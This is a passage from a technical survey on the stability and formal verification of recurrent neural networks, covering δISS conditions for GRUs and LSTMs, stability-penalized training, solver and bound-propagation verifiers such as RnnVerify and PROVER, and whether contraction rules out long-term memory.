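The conditions also depend on where runs may start. If the initial state can lie anywhere between −λ and λ, with λ > 1, the bounds on the gates and the state grow with λ. For the one-unit GRU with W_z = 0.2, allowing λ = 2 raises the left side of the condition from 0.917 to 1.26. Bonassi and colleagues say that the general version "might be very conservative" and recommend starting inside the box. This restriction loses little, because a run that starts outside the box enters it anyway, and the guarantee applies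 from then on.

### The LSTM

For the LSTM, the comparison system needs two variables, one for the size of c and one for the size of h. Bounding the gates by f̄, ī and ō as before gives

|cₜ₊₁| ≤ f̄ |c| + ī‖W_g‖ |h| + terms in the input and bias,  |hₜ₊₁| ≤ ō |cₜ₊₁|.

The second row of the resulting 2 × 2 matrix is ō times the first, so its eigenvalues are 0 and f̄ + ōī‖W_g‖. The LSTM is ISS if

f̄ + ō ī ‖W_g‖ < 1.

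Terzi, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini published this condition in 2021, using the largest singular value as the norm of W_g. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, replace it with f̄ + ī‖W_g‖ < 1 in the row-sum norm. They see an advantage in omitting the output gate, because the training penalty then involves fewer parameters. But ō is always below 1, so omitting it makes the test stricter for the same norm of W_g. The eigenvalue argument also works in the row-sum norm and would keep ō.

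Including the output gate makes the condition less conservative. For a one-unit LSTM whose gates have recurrent weights of 0.5 and no other weights, and whose candidate g has recurrent weight W_g = 0.6 and input weight 0.4, the condition gives 0.855 with the output gate and 0.996 without it. If the gates have no weights at all, the condition with the output gate holds for any W_g between −2 and 2, and the one without it only for values between −1 and 1. The linearized LSTM has the same matrix as the GRU, with W_g in place of W_r, so the true range is again −6 to 2.

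For δISS the products contribute further terms, and the cell state c needs a bound of its own. Unlike the GRU state it is not confined to a fixed box. Its limit is c̄ = ī ḡ/(1 − f̄), where ḡ bounds the candidate, so a forget gate that can come close to 1 allows a large cell state. The comparison matrix is

```
[ f̄       α                      ]
[ ō f̄     ō α + ¼ tanh(c̄)‖W_o‖  ]
```

with α = ī‖W_g‖ + ¼‖W_f‖c̄ + ¼‖W_i‖ḡ, and the LSTM is δISS if its largest eigenvalue ρ is below 1.

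### Tightening the box, and a recovery time

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, observe that this calculation can use a tighter bound on h. It starts from |h| ≤ 1 but implies the smaller bound |h| ≤ ō tanh(c̄). Repeating the calculation with this bound gives smaller gate bounds, a smaller c̄ and an even smaller bound on h. They prove that the resulting boxes are all invariant, each inside the one before, and that ρ never increases. With no repetitions, the test is the same as Terzi and colleagues' 2021 test.

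In the one-unit LSTM above, ρ is 1.06 at the start, so the 2021 test fails. One repetition lowers it to 0.89, two to 0.84 and three to 0.82. The run must then start inside the smaller box, a restriction Yoshihara and colleagues consider harmless because practitioners usually start an LSTM at zero.

Their gate bounds also keep the sign of the bias. A forget gate with bias −5 and other weights that sum to at most 1 has a value of at most s(−4) ≈ 0.02. Their bound for this gate is 0.5, while a bound built from absolute values is s(6) ≈ 0.998.

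Yoshihara and colleagues mainly use ρ to bound recovery time. Suppose a sensor glitch disturbs the input, which then returns to what it would have been. The recovery time is the number of further steps until the output stays within a tolerance e of the undisturbed output. δISS implies that this time is finite, but earlier work did not show how long it is. Their method bounds the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed states by multiplying its largest possible initial size by ρᵗ and a factor for temporary growth. It then finds the first step after which the bound stays small enough. The calculation uses only the weights and the assumed range of the input. Without the growth factor, a hundredfold reduction in the one-unit example takes 39 steps at ρ = 0.89 and 23 at ρ = 0.82.

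The estimate was tested on 20 LSTMs with random weights. Twenty repetitions lowered ρ by 32% on average, after which the guarantee covered all 20 networks, and the error in the estimated recovery time fell steadily. The repetitions improved the estimate much less on an LSTM trained to predict the water levels in a two-tank system, so tests on random weights can overstate how well the method works.

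### Enforcing the condition during training

A trained network rarely satisfies these conditions unless the training procedure promotes them. Standard training software does not handle constraints, so the usual approach is to add a penalty to the loss. For each layer, Bonassi and colleagues compute the residual ν, which is the left side of the δISS condition minus 1. They penalize ν steeply above −0.05 and reward it very slightly below that. Training stops only when every layer satisfies the condition and the validation error no longer improves. Unlike a direct parameterization, a penalty does not guarantee in advance that the trained network will satisfy the condition, but checking the final weights requires computing only a few matrix norms.

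The test used a simulated plant of four connected water tanks and two pumps, with only two of the four water levels available to the network. Both networks had three layers of seven neurons and were trained on 20 experiments of 1,500 samples each. The fit index is 100% for a perfect prediction and 0% for one no better than predicting the mean.

| | With the δISS penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on five test sequences | 97.05% | 97.21% |
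| Test mean squared error | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Residuals ν | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

Bonassi and colleagues conclude that the condition does not harm accuracy when the plant has the same stability property, and mainly slows training. They checked the plant's δISS numerically, with 2,000 random pairs of runs. The evidence fits their conclusion but comes from one small network of each kind on one benign plant. The residuals above 3,000 do not show that the unconstrained network is unstable, because the condition contains the factor 1 + eᵃ and moderately large gate weights are enough to produce such a number.

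De Carli and colleagues ran 12 trials of 2 to 7.5 hours on a real shrink tunnel, an oven that seals plastic film around packs of bottles, and used the data to predict 12 temperatures from 7 inputs. Their early-stopping rule saves weights only if they satisfy the ISS condition, so the returned network always satisfies it. The LSTM trained this way had the highest median fit, slightly ahead of a GRU trained with the ISS penalty of Bonassi and colleagues. Both did better than the same networks trained without a penalty, and a physics-based model with 74 parameters did worst.

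A stability constraint could plausibly improve accuracy with so little data, since it can act as a regularizer. But De Carli and colleagues tested on a single trial. They also chose the layer sizes and learning rates for training with the penalty and reused them for training without it, which favors the constrained networks.

Yoshihara and colleagues penalize ρ above 1 − ε, so a larger ε requires stronger stability. They varied ε from 0.1 to 0.5 on the two-tank system, and as it grew, the recovery time fell and the prediction error rose. They warn that applying the method to an unstable system can be counterproductive. On tasks that need long memory, they expect a greater loss of accuracy and a looser time estimate.

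Control engineers accept these drawbacks because δISS makes a model easier to use. In their survey, Bonassi and colleagues point out that the hidden states of such a model cannot be measured and usually have no physical meaning, so the correct initial state is unknown. With δISS, the effect of the initial state fades over time. Bonassi and Scattolini train one GRU as a model of the plant and another as an approximate inverse of that model, which serves as the controller. The controller also receives the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, an arrangement related to the Youla parameterization. They enforce δISS on both networks to guarantee that the closed loop is stable. On the four-tank plant, the scheme performed about as well as a model predictive controller, with far less computation during operation.

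### Doing without the products

Better tests exist for ungated networks. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2022) covers networks of the form xₜ₊₁ = σ(A xₜ + B uₜ), where some coordinates of σ may be the identity. If the activations have slopes of at most 1 in absolute value, the network is δISS when AᵀPA ≺ P for some positive definite P whose off-diagonal entries are zero in every row and column that belongs to a nonlinear neuron. When all neurons are nonlinear, this is the diagonal scaling test. Linear coordinates, such as stored past inputs, may share a full block of P.

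D'Amico and colleagues prove that every network satisfying any of three earlier conditions also satisfies theirs, where the network classes overlap, and give examples that satisfy only theirs. In one example, a matrix with rows (0.4178, −0.8544) and (0.8199, 0.3573) satisfies their condition with P close to a multiple of the identity. It fails an older condition that replaces the entries by their absolute values, which raises the largest eigenvalue to 1.225. The GRU and LSTM conditions lose the signs of the weights in much the same way, but the condition of D'Amico and colleagues cannot replace them because it does not cover networks with gates.

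Hilgert and Schwung attribute the conservatism of the GRU conditions to worst-case norm bounds and global Lipschitz constants. They change the network rather than the stability test, using a gated cell with an affine state update that fits the Lur'e form. They report that this cell predicts about as accurately as a standard GRU or LSTM on CMAPSS, a NASA benchmark of simulated jet engines.

The cell is meant for soft sensors, which estimate a quantity that is hard to measure and pass it to a controller. Hilgert and Schwung combine plant, controller and network in one Lur'e system and look for a Lyapunov function that adds integrals of the activation functions to a quadratic term, a form that goes back to Lur'e and Postnikov. The integrals bring information about the shape of each activation into the LMI, which a purely quadratic function does not. If the LMI has a solution, the whole loop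 is globally asymptotically stable. Hilgert and Schwung demonstrate the method on a linearized boiler model.

They describe the stability theorem behind the LMI as nonconservative, but it is only a sufficient condition, though less restrictive than older ones such as the circle criterion. It proves that a single equilibrium is stable, which is weaker than δISS. It also cannot certify a GRU already in service, since the engineer has to train the modified cell from scratch.

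## Asking a solver a specific question: unrolling, invariants and bound propagation

People who deploy a network usually have a narrower question than how large its gain is or how fast it contracts. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of whether noise of a given loudness can make a speech classifier label a recording of "stop" as "go". A solver-based verifier addresses this question by combining the network's equations with constraints on the permitted inputs and the forbidden output, then searching for a solution. If one exists, the solver can return the offending input, which anyone can check by running the network. If none exists, the search proves that no permitted input produces the forbidden output, whereas an infeasible LMI provides neither a counterexample nor a proof.

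A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it also returns a proof whenever a property holds and a counterexample whenever it doesn't.

Solver queries also make sense for networks with no finite gain. Network B, xₜ₊₁ = tanh(1.5xₜ + uₜ), stores one bit in the sign of its state. Suppose a strong input has just set the state to a value between 0.6 and 1, and all later inputs have magnitude at most 0.1. An engineer who relies on the stored bit wants to know whether the state can ever fall below 0.6.

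### Unrolling and its binary choices

Existing solvers can handle the feed-forward network that unrolling produces. With ReLU activations, the only obstacle to solving the problem as a linear program is the kink at zero. If a neuron's input v can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the solver introduces a binary variable δ and requires

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w ≤ uδ,  w ≤ v − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces w = v, and setting δ = 0 forces w = 0. Once every δ has a value, all the constraints are linear, and the problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers split the problem into the same cases but try to postpone each split until it is needed.

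A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable. In the worst case, n neurons over T steps need nT binary variables, so eight neurons over 20 steps need 160, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks. RNN-SDP avoids this search but is not complete.

For ReLU networks and a fixed T, an exact solver with enough time will either prove the property or find a counterexample. Tanh can't be encoded exactly in the same way, so the solver must bound it between piecewise-linear functions, and a counterexample it finds may not occur in the actual network. The fixed T is a more serious limit, because a property can hold for T steps and fail later. For example, if the inputs to Network B can be up to 0.25 in magnitude and the state starts at 1, the state stays above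 0.6 for six steps, but a constant input of −0.25 brings it down to about 0.589 at the seventh.

No algorithm can remove the limit on sequence length for every network. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) present the emptiness problem for recurrent networks as undecidable. The problem is to decide whether a network accepts at least one input sequence.

### Replacing the recurrence with an invariant

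An inductive invariant removes the copies of the network. Jacoby and colleagues cut the recurrent connection and treat the stored state as an ordinary input. They add one more input, t, for the time step. Then they propose bounds on the state and put two queries to a feed-forward solver:

1. If the state satisfies the bounds at step t and the input is permitted, can the next state violate the bounds for step t + 1?
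2. If the state satisfies the bounds, can the output be one of the forbidden ones?

If the answer to both is no, and the starting state satisfies the bounds, the property holds. Both queries concern a network about as large as the original, whatever the horizon. If the answer to the first query is yes, the method loosens the bounds, and if the answer to the second is yes, it tightens them. The state that the solver finds in the second query may be one that the network never reaches, so it does not disprove the property. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

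The induction is the same as for an invariant ellipsoid, but the solver checks it with the exact ReLU function instead of a sector bound. The bounds are cruder in shape than an ellipsoid because Jacoby and colleagues bound each neuron separately, between α(t − 1) and β(t − 1) for constants α and β. In a layer with several recurrent neurons, the bounds depend on one another, so Jacoby and colleagues use a MILP to find constants that hold for all the neurons at once.

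Bounds that grow with time usually prove a property only up to a stated horizon, and sometimes the bounds themselves fail beyond it. In an example from Jacoby and colleagues, one neuron adds up inputs between −3 and 3, and a second neuron adds up the first neuron's outputs. They prove that the second neuron's value is at most 9t after t steps, but only for t up to 5. At step 6 the value can reach 63, while 9t is only 54.

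For Network B, the linear bounds fail because a lower bound of 0.6 at the second step would become 1.2 at the third, which is outside tanh's range. A constant bound works, with "the state lies between 0.6 and 1" as the invariant. The solver checks whether one step can leave that interval when the input is at most 0.1 in size. It cannot, because the next state is at least 0.664 by the earlier interval calculation. This one-step query therefore proves that a state starting in the interval stays there for all time.

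The 2020 experiments used six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons, mostly in layers without memory. Each network had one or two recurrent layers with two, four or eight neurons. The researchers took 25 random inputs, held each constant over time, and allowed each coordinate to change by at most 0.01. For each horizon from 2 to 20 steps, they asked whether the runner-up label could overtake the correct one. The table shows for how many of the 25 inputs their tool, RnnVerify, proved that the runner-up could not.

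| Recurrent neurons per layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Over all 2,850 queries, RnnVerify succeeded on 67%, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 95 minutes. The other 33% were inconclusive. Jacoby and colleagues attribute these to bounds that grow with t, while the neurons' values typically do not grow much. Bounding each neuron separately probably also worsened the results for wider layers, because it ignores how the neurons' values vary together. A successful proof rules out only a change to the runner-up label, so it is weaker than a proof that the label cannot change.

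On a smaller network, they also compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, a 2019 unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues. With 180 steps, RnnVerify solved a query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

### Linear bounds through LSTM cells

The encodings above do not cover the gate products in an LSTM. Ryou and colleagues bound each product between two planes. For σ(x)tanh(y), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, they compute the ranges of x and y, which give a rectangle. They sample 100 points in it and use a linear program to find the plane that stays below the surface at those points and lies as close to it as possible. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so they compute the exact largest violation, which must occur at a corner of the rectangle or where a derivative vanishes, and lower the plane by that amount. They find the upper plane in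 the same way.

To prove that the correct label beats another, the verifier, PROVER, needs a positive lower bound on the difference between their scores. It starts from that difference and repeatedly replaces each quantity with its plane, working backwards through the layers and time steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to minimize over the permitted changes.

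The plane closest to the surface doesn't always give the best final bound. PROVER therefore computes five lower planes for each product, by sampling from the whole rectangle and from four triangles within it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the final bound. This bound must be positive to complete the proof. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the closest planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, and the adjusted planes raise it to 0.01.

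The ranges keep this method closer to the actual network than a global slope restriction, since a saturated neuron gets a tight bound. The method's main weakness is that loose planes at one step widen the ranges at the next, so errors accumulate as they do in Reach-SDP.

Ryou and colleagues measured this on MNIST digits, cutting each image into a few frames that the LSTM reads in turn. They allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 and tried to certify the first 100 correctly classified images.

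| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Certified, closest planes | Certified, adjusted planes | Time, adjusted planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Quadrupling the units did not lower the success rate, but going from four frames to seven cut it by almost a third. When only one frame could change, the certified change was smaller for early frames than for late ones, because an error in the first frame passes through every later step. On the seven-frame network, PROVER took 348 seconds per image to find the largest change it could certify in the first frame with adjusted planes, and 65 seconds without adjusting them. POPQORN, an earlier verifier that uses the same kind of planes, took 2,160 seconds and certified smaller changes.

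PROVER was also the first tool to certify LSTM speech classifiers. For a classifier with two layers of 50 units, tested on single spoken words with 35 labels, it certified 75% of the recordings against noise 110 decibels quieter than the signal and 46% against noise 100 decibels quieter.

These proofs cover a fixed number of steps, and extending them to all time requires a containment check. For Network B, the range [0.6, 1] passes this check. The check fails if the ranges grow at every step, as they do when errors accumulate.

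### Tighter planes and selective splitting

Later work reduces the accumulated error in two ways. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the upper and lower planes together. The planes enclose a flat-faced solid above the rectangle, and its volume is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at the centre. The paper's tool, DeepPrism, minimizes a weighted sum of that gap and a penalty on steep planes.

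On MNIST with seven frames and pixel changes of 0.012, DeepPrism certified 53% of images with one pair of planes per product, compared with 14% for PROVER's closest planes, and took about 12% longer. The advantage was much smaller on speech, with rates of 72% and 70% for spoken digits with noise at −80 decibels. The tools perform almost equally well once both combine several planes by gradient descent, because, according to Lin and colleagues, the adjustment dilutes the effect of the starting planes. The number of planes had a larger effect. With pixel changes of 0.020 on a two-layer LSTM, dividing each rectangle into 16 smaller ones certified 64% of images, compared with 20% for four triangles, and took 1.7 times as long.

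Abstraction refinement brings back some of the case distinctions that bound propagation avoids. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts with POPQORN's linear bounds. If these don't prove robustness, it picks one neuron at one time step whose input may be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. A ReLU is exactly linear in each case. For tanh and the sigmoid, the bounds become tighter, and the best place to split may not be zero. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for all later steps and must prove robustness in both cases.

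Splitting every such neuron would bring back the exponential growth of the unrolled problem, so Lin and Hong score neurons with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each hidden value contributes to the output. They keep the five highest-scoring candidates and split the earliest ones first, since a tighter bound at an early step helps all the later ones. They allow at most 31 splits.

They tested plain recurrent networks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, presented as sequences. For each image, they raised the permitted change in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, and then tried refinement at that size. With 64 ReLU neurons, refinement verified 32 of the 50 images at 8 time steps but only 12 at 32 steps. With 64 tanh neurons, the number fell from 30 to 4. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error from a longer sequence. On small LSTMs with seven steps, refinement verified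 between 8 and 15 of 50 digits, depending on the width.

A rescued image may have gained only 0.001 in certified change, so these counts are a poor measure of how much tighter the bounds became. Refinement took longer than the linear bounds in every setting, especially with tanh. Lin and Hong describe the method as sound but incomplete, since a failure may mean only that the budget was too small.

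### Reachable sets of recurrent controllers

In a control loop, the question is usually which states the plant can reach. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study a loop in which one ReLU recurrent network models the plant and another controls it. They compute the exact set of states the loop can reach after t steps, and can also compute every starting state that leads to a given target, such as a collision.

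They represent these sets as hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where each entry of ξ ranges between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds entries that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that the entries must satisfy, so it can describe a union of many convex pieces. The graph of a ReLU around zero consists of two line segments, and one binary entry is enough to select between them.

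Zhang and Xu link the time steps by keeping pairs of connected values, such as a layer's previous hidden state and its current input from the layer below, instead of explicitly unrolling the network. But the set at step t still contains the generators and equations from all earlier steps, so every ReLU that can switch adds a binary entry at every step, as in an unrolled MILP.

They therefore let the user limit the number of binary entries. The remaining ReLUs get a convex relaxation, which replaces the two segments with the triangle they span. For an input between l < 0 and u > 0, that triangle has area ½|l|u, and the method uses these areas to decide which ReLUs to relax. Unlike Lin and Hong's scores, the area measures only the local error, not how strongly it affects later steps. Relaxation can make the computed set larger than the true one. If the computed set doesn't intersect the unsafe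 region, the loop is safe at that step. Otherwise, the user can raise the limit and compute again, up to the exact set.

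## Does a contraction guarantee rule out long-term memory?

Network B cannot have a global contraction certificate, even though a one-step solver query proves that it keeps its stored bit under small inputs. The usual objection to contraction generalizes from this case. If any two runs with the same later inputs approach each other exponentially, an event far in the past has almost no effect on the current state, so a network that must act on that event will fail. Defenders reply that useful memory is finite and that a designer can set the contraction rate as close to 1 as the task requires.

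A short proof shows that contraction rules out memory of unlimited duration but allows memory of any finite duration. It remains open what a network must give up to have a long finite memory, and whether practical tasks need unlimited memory.

### Contraction as a sliding window

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ < 1, whatever the input. This is contraction with K = 1. They compare such a network with a truncated copy that, at each time step, starts from the zero state k steps earlier and processes only the last k inputs. A k-layer feed-forward network can compute this copy.

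Suppose the network starts at zero and rests there under zero input. Let B bound the size of the inputs and L the sensitivity of the update to its input. Then the δISS bound for contracting networks gives |xₜ| ≤ LB/(1 − λ) at every step. Now go back k steps. The full network was at some state within this bound, and the copy was at zero. Both then receive the same k inputs, so

|xₜ − copy at step t| ≤ λᵏ LB/(1 − λ).

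The error falls below ε once k reaches ln(LB/((1 − λ)ε)) / ln(1/λ). An output map with Lipschitz constant M multiplies the error by at most M.

For Network A, tanh keeps the state within 1, so the error is at most 0.8ᵏ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 21 steps, since 0.8²⁰ is about 0.0115 and 0.8²¹ about 0.0092. The same calculation gives 44 steps at λ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. For rates near 1, ln(1/λ) is close to 1 − λ, so the window grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − λ).

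The rate alone does not determine the window if K is larger than 1. A delay line with 100 states moves each input along by one state per step and drops it at the end. Two runs with the same inputs agree exactly after 100 steps, so the line contracts at rate 0.8, but only with K of about 4 billion. It holds the last 100 inputs exactly. A contracting network can therefore store a finite history without loss, though this design needs one state for each step it stores.

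### Training the network or training the window

The proof covers a network whose weights are fixed. If one trains the full network and the truncated copy separately, small differences between their gradients might accumulate and lead to different weights. Miller and Hardt show that this does not happen under certain assumptions. Truncation changes the gradient by at most γkλᵏ, where γ is of order 1/(1 − λ)². The gradient itself changes by at most β per unit change in the weights, where β is of order 1/(1 − λ)³. If both networks start from the same weights and take N steps of sizes α, α/2, α/3 and so on, their final weights differ by at most

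α γ k λᵏ N^(αβ+1).

This tends to zero as k grows, so the two trained networks make nearly the same predictions if the window is long enough.

The assumptions are strong. The loss and the update must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the inputs must be bounded. After each step, the algorithm must project the weights back onto a compact convex set in which every network contracts at rate λ. The step sizes shrink faster than most practitioners would choose. In simulations with random linear and tanh networks at λ = 0.75, the weight difference grew roughly as the bound predicts when the step sizes followed this schedule, but not when they were constant or shrank like 1/√i, where i counts the steps.

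The window needed for training also grows much faster as λ nears 1. When α = 1, λᵏ must cancel a factor of N^β, so k must be at least about β ln N/(1 − λ). This is of order 1/(1 − λ)⁴, so going from λ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000, compared with about 10 for a network with fixed weights. The theorem is therefore of little use for training networks with long memories at any practical window length.

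### Results on four tasks

Miller and Hardt trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, each with one recurrent layer, on four tasks. Three were to predict the next chord in Bach chorales, the next word of a text and the next character of a text. The fourth was to label the words of airline queries (for instance as a departure city). They tuned the training settings for the unconstrained networks, then retrained with the same settings while projecting the weights after every step onto a set that guarantees stability. For the plain network, they kept the largest singular value of W below 1. For the LSTM, they limited the row sums of the recurrent weight matrices.

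| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Query labels, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

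Enforcing stability barely hurt the plain network and slightly improved its results on the word task. It made the LSTM much worse on both text tasks. On the word task, the stable LSTM's perplexity was about 18% higher than the unconstrained LSTM's. A perplexity of 100 means that predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. On the character task, the stable LSTM did no better than the stable plain network.

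Part of this loss probably comes from the LSTM condition rather than from stability itself. Let f̄ be the largest value of the forget gate. The condition limits the row sums of the recurrent weights to (1 − f̄)/4 for the candidate and (1 − f̄)² for the forget gate. An LSTM that keeps its cell state for a long time needs a forget gate near 1. At f̄ = 0.99 the two limits are 0.0025 and 0.0001, so these recurrent weights must be close to zero. Miller and Hardt call the conditions fairly restrictive and acknowledge that weaker ones might close the gap.

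They also argue that the gap overstates how much performance is lost by requiring stability. On real text, they used gradient ascent to look for pairs of hidden states that the unconstrained LSTM would drive apart. After about 80 time steps on characters and 100 on words, even the worst pairs they found had moved closer together. A local search can miss the worst pair, so this suggests contraction without proving it. An LSTM that needs 80 steps to contract can carry information at least that far, which the constrained LSTM may not have been able to do. The result therefore supports contraction with a large K more than it supports the condition they imposed.

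Other measurements support this. For both unconstrained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to an input shrank towards zero for inputs further in the past. Longer windows improved accuracy only up to a point. On the music task, networks trained on short sequences were strongly unstable, with λ near 3.5, and scored better. At longer lengths, λ fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

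Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice. They don't conclude that recurrent networks are unnecessary, because the feed-forward version has k times as many weights and the structure of an LSTM may still help learning. Their tasks are also a poor test of whether contraction rules out long-term memory. Where stable and unconstrained networks perform equally well, they write, either the task needs no long-term memory or the unconstrained network has none.

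### A neuron that latches

Network B does have such memory. If its state rests at −0.858 and receives a single pulse of u = 2, the next state is tanh(−1.287 + 2) ≈ 0.61. With no further input, the state climbs to +0.858 and stays there. Inputs of magnitude up to 0.1 cannot push the state out of the interval [0.6, 1], so after the pulse the state stays positive forever if later inputs are that small. A copy truncated to a finite window cannot reproduce this, because a pulse older than the window has no effect on it.

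Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used this neuron, with its weight unspecified, as their model of memory. They required a system that stores information for an arbitrary time, resists noise and can be trained in reasonable time. They concluded that the first two requirements conflict with the third when training uses gradient descent.

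The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is the product of the update's Jacobians J at all the steps between. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces the difficulty to this product. To hold a bit against noise, the state must stay where the norm of J is below 1, because elsewhere a small disturbance can grow until it pushes the state towards the wrong rest point. But where the norm is below 1, the product shrinks exponentially. At Network B's outer rest points the slope is about 0.39, so after ten steps the derivative is below 0.0001. Training then gets almost no signal about how to change the input that set the bit.

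One of their theorems is in effect a regional contraction certificate. If J has norm at most λ < 1 within a distance d of the undisturbed trajectory, then disturbances of size up to (1 − λ)d never push the state more than d away from that trajectory. For Network B, written in terms of the activation's input, the theorem with the best choice of d guarantees that the bit survives disturbances of size up to about 0.11, while the true limit is about 0.208.

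The latch shows why vanishing gradients are weak evidence of a short memory. In a system with two stable rest points, small changes to the state die out, so gradients vanish, but the choice between the rest points persists. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) makes this distinction explicit. Unconstrained language models could therefore contain latches even though Miller and Hardt observed vanishing gradients in them. Their truncation test is stronger evidence of a short memory, because cutting off the distant inputs would remove what a latch had stored.

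Bengio and colleagues also tried to train the neuron to output +0.8 or −0.8 at the end of a sequence. They made the first three inputs adjustable and followed them with Gaussian noise. For sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded with strong noise or a small initial weight. In a second experiment, they fixed the noise variance at 0.2 and the initial weight at 1.25 and trained only the inputs. Success became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

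That second experiment may not isolate the gradient problem. A neuron with weight 1.25 is certain to keep its sign only if later inputs stay below about 0.078, but noise with variance 0.2 has a typical size of 0.45, so the neuron would often have lost the bit however well training had set it. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that long-term dependencies are unlearnable. They report that training on short sequences first quickly moves the weights to the right region. Simulated annealing, a random search, also solved all their test problems, though it took ten times longer.

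### Rates close to 1

A linear neuron, xₜ₊₁ = λxₜ + uₜ, with λ just below 1 is contracting and forgets slowly. At λ = 0.999, a pulse of size 2 leaves a trace of 0.74 after 1,000 steps. However, if each later input is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the accumulated noise has a typical size of about 2.1 by then and hides the trace. Network B holds its bit indefinitely under the same noise.

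A nonlinear layer in front of the neuron can fix this weakness. Two ReLUs can pass on only the part of the input that exceeds 0.2 in magnitude. This removes the noise, and the network still contracts. The pulse's trace is then 0.66 after 1,000 steps and about 0.00008 after 10,000 steps, when only a very sensitive output map could use it.

Even without contraction, a bound on the incremental ℓ2 gain limits how long an input pulse can keep changing the output. Suppose a pulse of size p must change the output by at least d for T steps. The squared output differences sum to at least Td², and a gain bound of γ allows at most γ²p², so T ≤ (γp/d)². With γ = 10, the tightest bound in the F-16 experiments with recurrent equilibrium networks, a pulse of size 2 can change the output by at least 1 for at most 400 steps. This does not limit how long a network can store a value if the value affects the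 output only once, when it is read out.

Rates near 1 also make training harder. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, show this for the linear neuron, whose gradients cannot explode in the usual sense as long as |λ| < 1. The same λ acts at every step, so a change in λ alters all the updates whose effects are still in the state. The derivative of the state with respect to λ, call it s, obeys

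sₜ₊₁ = λsₜ + xₜ.

The state x is a running sum of inputs, and s is a running sum of states. For random inputs with variance 1 and no correlation over time, the mean square of x is 1/(1 − λ²), and that of s is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³. The typical size of s rises from about 16 at λ = 0.9 to 501 at 0.99 and 15,800 at 0.999, so a step that is safe for a short memory overshoots badly for a long one. Correlated inputs make the growth worse.

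Zucchet and Orvieto propose two remedies. The first scales the input by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the size of the state constant. The second trains a number ν instead of λ, with λ = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal changes in ν move λ less and less as it approaches 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the two remedies together keep the derivative with respect to ν near 0.7 for all λ close to 1. If the inputs are correlated, they help only partly. Both remedies depend on each neuron having its own λ. In a full weight matrix, each entry typically affects every eigenvalue, so the sensitivity spreads over all the weights. Orthogonal matrices, whose eigenvalues all have size exactly 1, prevent vanishing and exploding gradients but can remain just as sensitive.

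Zucchet and Orvieto borrow the phrase "curse of memory" from *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, E and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to continuous-time linear networks that imitate a linear system. The networks are stable, so their response to a past input is a sum of decaying exponentials. If the target's memory also decays exponentially, the error falls as a power of the number of neurons. For targets with long-term memory, the number of neurons needed and the training time both grow exponentially. The analysis does not cover nonlinear networks, which can latch.

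### Guarantees that allow several rest points

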